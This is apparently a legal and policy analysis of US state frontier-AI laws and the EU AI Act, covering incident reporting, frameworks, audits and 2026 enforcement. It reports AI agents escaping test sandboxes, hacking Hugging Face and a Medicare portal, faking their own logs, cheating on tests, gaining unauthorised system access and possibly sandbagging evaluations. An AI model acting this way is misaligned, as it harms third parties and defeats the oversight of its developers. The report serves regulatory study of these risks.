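| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | The same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

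The three states define their main terms almost identically. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents, publish basic facts about the models it releases and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the laws penalize only large developers for breaking these duties. For a smaller company, no penalty backs the duties from the start, unless the state can find one in another law. Few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can afford enough computing to count as frontier developers, but a start-up with rich investors could.

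### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
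- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
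2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only deception can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. The table applies the definition to some hypothetical events.

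| Event | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy the weights of an unreleased model | Not unless someone is hurt | Theft alone is not an incident |
| A model steals $10 million from bank accounts on its own | Probably not | Nobody is hurt, and the loss is far below $1 billion |
| A model in internal use edits its logs to hide that it switched off a monitor | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The developer makes the first judgment |
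| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No | The definition excludes such tests |
| A model openly ignores an order to stop, and nobody is hurt | No | There is no deception and no injury |

Unlike the nuclear rules, the state AI laws don't generally require reports of near misses. The wording is slightly broader in the whistleblower protections of California's SB 53, where a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property.

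SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but does not require it to review the definition of an incident.

### When the deadline starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

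The date a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than the number of days it allows. Suppose engineers work out on June 1 that a model hid its actions from a monitor, but a company committee doesn't decide until June 20 that this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the engineers' knowledge may be enough to start the clock, which would make the report due on June 4. In California, the company could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only on June 20 and had until July 5 to report it. The state could reply that discovering the facts was enough, which would make the deadline June 16.

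All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning of the danger. But the deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves steal a model's weights and plan to use them in an attack, the theft doesn't yet meet that definition, so on a literal reading the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply.

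The report can be brief. It gives the date, why the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also cover whether the event involved internal use. The report need not explain the cause or planned repairs, as a nuclear operator's written report must. New York's new office may require more information after an incident, because the RAISE Act lets it add reporting requirements by regulation.

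### Confidential reports on internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to the change.

The duty to summarise covers "any assessment", so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. This gives developers an incentive not to assess, just as chemical manufacturers have an incentive not to test. The state laws reduce the problem by requiring each large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the developer decides how often and how thoroughly to assess these risks.

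In California, developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries through an online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The state must review the developers' reports and may review the public's, but doesn't have to.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an unfixed security flaw, but the exemption covers the whole report, even if it is old or its contents are harmless. Officials may still share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies.

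New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. New York's may contain a drafting mistake, because it refers to internal-use reports under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone requesting a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't apply because of this mismatch.

The public will get only anonymised and combined information about incidents, in annual reports that start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outsiders will not know which developers have filed reports, so they can't tell when an incident report is missing, the way anyone can look up a clinical trial and see that its results are missing.

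### Making a company follow its own framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. SB 53 does not set the thresholds, but it makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

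This makes a formerly voluntary promise a legal duty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A company can update its framework when a new kind of test appears, without waiting for the legislature.

The disadvantage is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will test the safeguards of any model that scores above 50% on a test of hacking ability, while another promises only to "consider appropriate external input". Each releases a model that scores 60%, and only one outside team has tested its safeguards. The first developer has broken the law, but the second probably has not.

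The laws limit this in two ways. New York requires the framework to describe the company's approach "in detail", which gives the state some basis for rejecting an empty one. In all three states, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that weakens a promise therefore has to disclose the change. But the 30 days start with the change, so a company could relax a threshold on June 1, release a model on June 2 and publish the new threshold at the end of the month.

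### When a developer must disclose a dangerous capability

None of the three state laws requires a developer to report a dangerous capability simply because it has found one, even if the model can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. The developer's duty to disclose depends on what it does with the model.

| Situation | What the company must disclose under the state laws |
|---|---|
| A large developer finds this in an assessment under its framework, then releases the model | A public summary of the assessment and its results, by the time of release |
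| It uses the model only internally | A confidential summary to the state, if it has assessed the catastrophic risk from that use |
| It neither uses nor releases the model | Nothing, unless its framework promises more |
| It discovers the capability a month after release | Nothing to the public until it releases a new or substantially modified model |
| A smaller frontier developer releases the model | Nothing about the capability |

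The duty in the first row requires the most disclosure, but the company writes the summary and may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The duty covers only assessments the company carried out under its framework, so if an engineer discovers the capability while working on something else, the company might not have to mention it.

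The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knows its model is useful to hackers can't announce that it isn't. If the company made that announcement honestly and discovered the capability later, the ban doesn't clearly require a correction, because it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The duty to report chemical hazards is much broader on this point, because it applies even to a chemical that has never left the laboratory. A comparable AI law would start the reporting period when a developer had good reason to believe its model had a dangerous capability, whether or not it released the model.

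### Audits and whistleblowers

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

A large developer must hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to work on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

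The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident. The auditor may still find an unreported one, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. The state has no clear right to read the unredacted audit report. Even when officials ask for access, the developer may make the redactions the act permits.

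California has taken a more voluntary approach to outside checking. Two September 2026 measures cover voluntary outside assessment (SB 813) and the registration of AI auditors (AB 1405).

SB 53 relies more on employees. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when those staff have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act itself has none.

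### The EU's rules and their first test

The EU's AI Act gives the regulator more ways to find out what a developer knows. The European Commission says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks, which include harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Article 55 of the act also requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

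Most of the relevant companies have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to meet these duties. Companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply.

A company that knows its model has a dangerous capability must therefore assess and reduce the risk, and the AI Office can ask for the evidence. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

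Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The first big test concerns two sets of incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that by July 31 the Commission was in talks with both companies about the incidents.

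The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On December 6, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was studying the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

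It is unclear whether the act covers these incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from tests, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. If the act doesn't apply, the EU's stronger powers would be of little use for incidents that begin before release.

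The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has delayed some of the AI Act's other rules, but not the enforcement powers over these models.

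### Federal efforts to displace the state laws

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. According to IAPP, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act soon after the order, in December 2025.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The federal self-regulation plan of September 2026 can't override the state laws by itself either. Congress could override them by statute, but by early December 2026 it had not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it.

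SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. A defence contract that prohibited a company from telling anyone about an incident might therefore excuse the company from reporting it to California.

California and New York may also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their incident reporting rules, if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on companies that opt in.

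Illinois offers broader relief, but on stricter conditions. A developer that follows an approved federal standard can count as complying with the whole act, not only its incident rules. The standard must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so one that let companies audit themselves would not qualify.

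## Two early tests of California's frontier AI law

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks. The duty to report incidents got its first serious test in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its document on managing severe risks. That month, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of violating the framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI had released the model without safeguards to stop it from working against its developer, for example by deceiving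 staff or sabotaging safety research. According to the Midas Project, the framework required these safeguards for a model this capable.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

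The two readings differ only for a model that is good at hacking but can't work alone for long. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used indirect tests and its staff's judgment to place GPT-5.3-Codex in that group. Its defence therefore depended both on its reading of its own sentence and on test results that outsiders could not fully check.

SB 53 doesn't say how to interpret an unclear framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for frameworks would give companies a reason to write clearly. Without one, a company could make a vague promise, wait to see what its model can do, and then choose the interpretation that permits the release. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by clarifying the sentence first.

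The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. Still, The Midas Project had found a possible breach within about a week by comparing OpenAI's published promise with what the company published about the model. This method could not have uncovered an incident that OpenAI did not disclose.

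### Who disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion

The public learned about the July intrusion into Hugging Face in stages. The table draws on *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
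|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI | In a separate incident, an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models, one of them unreleased, had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability |
| The following days | Anthropic and Meta | Their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |
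| Late August | METR and Redwood Research | About 700 agents had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs |
| September | Reuters | OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to report it. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

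This matters for any deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does. If OpenAI discovered the incident on or after July 6, its public statement came within 15 days. It would have met New York's 72-hour limit only if, before July 18, it had no reasonable grounds to believe that a reportable incident had occurred. But neither deadline starts for a company that hasn't noticed anything, so a developer with poor monitoring can comply with both while its agents operate undetected on the internet.

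KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The company therefore disclosed a good deal that the law did not clearly require. But it had little chance of keeping the attack secret once Hugging Face had published its own account and begun looking for the source.

The August findings came from outside investigators, but OpenAI decided what they could examine. METR and Redwood, two AI research organisations, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that their report was good but hardly dealt with OpenAI's failures as an organisation.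 That gap matters because what the company knew and when would decide whether it had met a reporting deadline.

### The four categories, one by one

Arnold and Llerena asked in July whether the California, New York and Illinois laws required OpenAI to report the intrusion. The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so the same analysis applies to each.

| Category | Facts of the intrusion | Is it met? |
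|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | Nobody reported an injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Losses were limited, far below the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions, and some faked their logs | Disputed |

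The incident must meet all three elements of the last category, the first of which is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public reports did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Their attempt to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers could be read as deceiving OpenAI or as simply using every available means to solve the task. The faked logs, which became public a month later, make deception much easier to argue.

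The second element excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, and their reading fits the text better than KQED's broader reading, which is that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to see whether its models could hack targets inside a closed environment, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

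The third element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of what it does, and that an attack with limited losses and no injuries is far less severe than one causing mass casualties. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the statute lists both among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

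Much depends on the baseline against which an increase in risk is measured. Suppose a developer believed there was a 1% chance that its models would escape and cause a disaster, and after an incident like this one it raises its estimate to 3%. The models are no more dangerous than before, but the developer has learned that the danger is greater than it thought. The statute doesn't specify whether an incident that reveals existing risk "demonstrates" an increase, so a developer that would rather not report can say that it doesn't.

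Arnold and Llerena also object that the law's test makes a report depend on facts the report is supposed to help establish. A company or regulator may be unable to tell whether an agent was being deceptive, or whether the public is at greater risk, until someone has investigated.

### The state's answer

State officials concluded that the intrusion was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His office receives the reports, and a spokesperson for it later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but this attack was unusual because it was carried out by hundreds of agents that had escaped their developer's control.

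Snow's conclusion was defensible on the facts public at the time. METR and Redwood have since published their findings about the faked logs, which make the case for deception stronger, but the question of catastrophic risk would still be open.

His statement could also affect other companies. A developer deciding whether to report a similar event can now point out that the office receiving the reports saw no need for one in the most serious case so far. The statement doesn't bind the courts or the attorney general, but it gives companies a reason to do less without any change to the law. The SEC staff also gave companies such a reason in 2017, with a nonbinding announcement that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped part of the minerals rule.

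At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't tell for certain because incident reports are confidential.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered the intrusion. He may be right, since that bill counted a model acting on its own initiative as a possible incident. But like SB 53, it required the incident to increase the risk of serious harm, so OpenAI could have raised a similar objection. The stronger argument for SB 1047 is that its annual outside audits might have found the problems at OpenAI without anyone having to classify them as incidents.

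Newsom's office responded that SB 53 was "designed to be updated", but the yearly review the law requires doesn't have to cover the definition of an incident.

### A different answer in Europe

The same event may have been reportable under EU law. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act did cover the intrusion, though it may not cover future ones. Other lawyers doubt that the act applies to a model that escapes from a test. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, but that doesn't settle the matter, since a company may report as a precaution.

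The EU's voluntary code of practice also has a more suitable category for an event like this. It asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, whether or not anyone is injured. A company that applied the code to the Hugging Face attack would have to judge how serious the breach was, but not what the agents were trying to conceal or how likely a catastrophe had become.

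### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for potentially serious incidents and maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had to learn of the attack from its victim, a problem that a monitoring duty would address. But OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as model behaviour that could get past "a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

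The next table applies that wording to several events from 2026. Two come from lawsuits filed in November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

| Event | Would OpenAI's wording cover it? | Reason |
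|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | They got past another company's security and reached its internal systems |
| OpenAI agents gain administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, as the state alleges | No | OpenAI is not a third party |
| An Anthropic model sends a false report to the Philadelphia police | No | It got past no security controls |
| An unreleased OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts to GitHub | Probably not | Posting doesn't compromise anyone's confidential information |

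The second event may be the most worrying of the four for anyone concerned about loss of control, because agents with that kind of access might be able to interfere with the systems meant to contain them. The proposed wording would have covered the incident that had already embarrassed OpenAI but not one that only OpenAI could see.

Critics also questioned OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that the new requirements could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals. OpenAI had made much the same point about small companies when it opposed state rules a year earlier. The objection would be weaker if the legislature applied the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, because a start-up with less than $500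 million in revenue would not have to meet it. Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they also help OpenAI.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had no obvious reason to want unreleased models covered. Calvin was sceptical of OpenAI's account of its past position on SB 53 but welcomed its acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release. The proposal came in the last days of California's legislative session, and OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in this way if the law stayed the same.

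### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). News organisations reported it on September 23. Australia's prime minister described the breach's direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

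At least two months therefore passed between the breach and the notification. OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for part of that time, as it was at first in the Hugging Face case, and aware but silent for the rest. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, but a reporting duty could shorten only the second.

SB 53 would probably have done neither. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the breach's minor effects fell far short of a catastrophe, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under the deception category. Any report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't list foreign governments among those with whom officials may share reports, and it doesn't require the developer to tell the victim.

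Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government had not announced the breach first. Without an announcement from the victim, the delay lasted months.

### From investigation to lawsuit

In early September Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He already had leverage from a binding agreement OpenAI signed with his office when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

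Attorneys general in other states also demanded information from OpenAI in a joint letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Most states have no frontier AI law to cite, but nearly all can use these general laws.

Bonta's office then sent subpoenas, and on November 16 it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The state wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

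The suit's caption cites two older laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials seek an end to a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs mention SB 53. The state could still rely on it indirectly, because breaking another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

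Building the case on the older laws makes sense. State officials had already told legislators that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so it would have been awkward to sue OpenAI for not reporting it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers only statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer carries out its framework. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state challenge a much wider range of claims, such as OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight.

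One allegation resembles a claim under SB 53. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies" on testing. That failure could also have violated SB 53, on the same theory as the Midas Project's complaint in February, but only if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk under SB 53 by keeping its stricter rules out of the framework.

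Four days earlier, four advocacy groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, had also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. They sought injunctive relief against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Like the Midas Project, they could not have sued under SB 53.

### Eighty alleged losses of control

In the state's suit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. The two figures may cover different kinds of events. For example, an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have visited might count as a loss of control without being serious enough to publish. But if the state's figure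 is right, the public has heard about only a minority of the cases.

The state also accuses OpenAI of repeated obstruction, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. It alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

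These are one side's claims, and a company can have legitimate reasons to resist a subpoena. Some documents may be legally privileged, and others could show attackers how to get past its defences. According to the state's account, the figure of 80 came from OpenAI, which suggests that the company cooperated to some extent.

OpenAI has disputed the suit in general terms. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that it seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, which gives his first point some support. But that point doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI withheld details of its own incidents, and other companies'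 conduct would not excuse misleading statements if OpenAI made them.

The state may learn more by suing than it did from its subpoenas. In discovery, its lawyers can ask OpenAI's engineers what they noticed in May, much as defendants in patent cases used to question inventors about the best mode.

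## How outsiders could check what AI developers report

California had to sue OpenAI before its lawyers could hope to question the company's engineers under oath. Checks built into a disclosure law could happen much earlier. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that SB 53 relies on developers to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify their claims. The report adds that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents.

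Suppose a developer sets an unreleased model to attack 100 simulated company networks, and it breaks into 62 of them without help. The developer's framework treats any score above 50 as a dangerous capability. The three state laws don't require the developer to report this result when it gets it.

### Triggers that do not require harm

The nuclear and chemical rules both require reports before anyone gets hurt. A similar AI rule could require a developer to notify the state within 72 hours of having facts that reasonably support the conclusion that a model has a dangerous capability. A score of 62 would trigger the duty, whatever the company planned to do with the model. The law would need its own standard for dangerous capability, because a company could raise the threshold in its framework from 50 to 70 to avoid reporting that score.

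The rule should also not depend on what a model intended. Best mode cases dragged on partly because they depended on what one inventor believed, and a model's intentions are even harder to establish. Arnold and Llerena argue that deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report, but not necessary for one. They would also require reports of stolen models even if the theft harmed nobody. The trigger for an incident report could be an event that shows up in a log, such as an agent connecting to a computer outside its test environment.

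Broad triggers could produce more reports than anyone can read, as EPA's backlog of chemical reports shows. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports short, allowing more time for those that don't require immediate action, and letting an agency adjust the triggers as it learns which events matter. That seems sensible, but an agency with this power could also narrow the triggers until almost nothing has to be reported, as the Treasury did with company ownership reporting.

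### A minimum duty to test

Broader reporting triggers give companies more reason to avoid testing, because a company that never runs a test has no results to report. Pesticide law addresses this by requiring manufacturers to test their products before selling them. The state AI laws require companies to summarize any assessment of internal use but set no minimum for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule encourages companies to assess less rigorously or not at all.

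A minimum duty could require each large developer to test its most capable model, released or not, every three months. According to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI audits, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing in June 2026 for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under such a duty, the developer would have to run a serious hacking test and report the score even if it was only 12.

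Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that periodic reports save time and remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. Officials would also notice if a report due on July 1 didn't arrive, whereas they can't tell when a company has kept quiet about an incident.

It is hard to decide what counts as an adequate test. SB 813, which became law in September, sets up a seven-member commission to write voluntary standards for AI audits. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to do this for every industry that uses AI, and that established standards bodies rely on thousands of specialists over many years. The objection is weaker if the standards cover only four dangers. Even so, a legislature would do better to name the dangers and the dates, let developers choose the tests, and have an outside auditor judge whether they chose serious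 ones.

### What tests can miss

A high score is better evidence than a low one. A score of 62 networks shows that the model can break into at least that many, but a score of 12 may be low because the testers gave the model poor tools, unclear instructions or too little computing power.

A result can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than 40 researchers, points out that a developer can change a system after outside assessors have finished, for example by training the model further or changing how several copies of it work together. It proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and that they lapse when those conditions change.

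Models can distort the results too. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, which could make them look more capable than they are. A model that deliberately held back would look less capable than it is.

If the model in the example skipped a third of the break-ins it could manage, its score would drop from 62 to about 41, and the developer would conclude that the model was below the threshold. No one could tell from the score alone that anything was wrong. Brundage and colleagues note that some assessors, such as Apollo Research, specialise in testing models for deception.

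Testers can reduce the risk of a falsely low score by training a copy of the model to bring out the capability. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published, and asked outsiders to criticise its methods. A law could require every report to say how hard the testers tried, including the time they spent, the tools they gave the model and any extra training. Readers could then give less weight to a score of 12 from one afternoon's work than to a 12 from a month of serious attempts, though neither would prove that the model was harmless.

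### Records and follow-up questions

Rules could require an AI developer, like the valve maker under the nuclear rules, to keep the results of every dangerous-capability test and a signed explanation for each result it decided not to report. If the company reported a score of 45, an investigator could ask for every run since January and might find an unreported score of 62.

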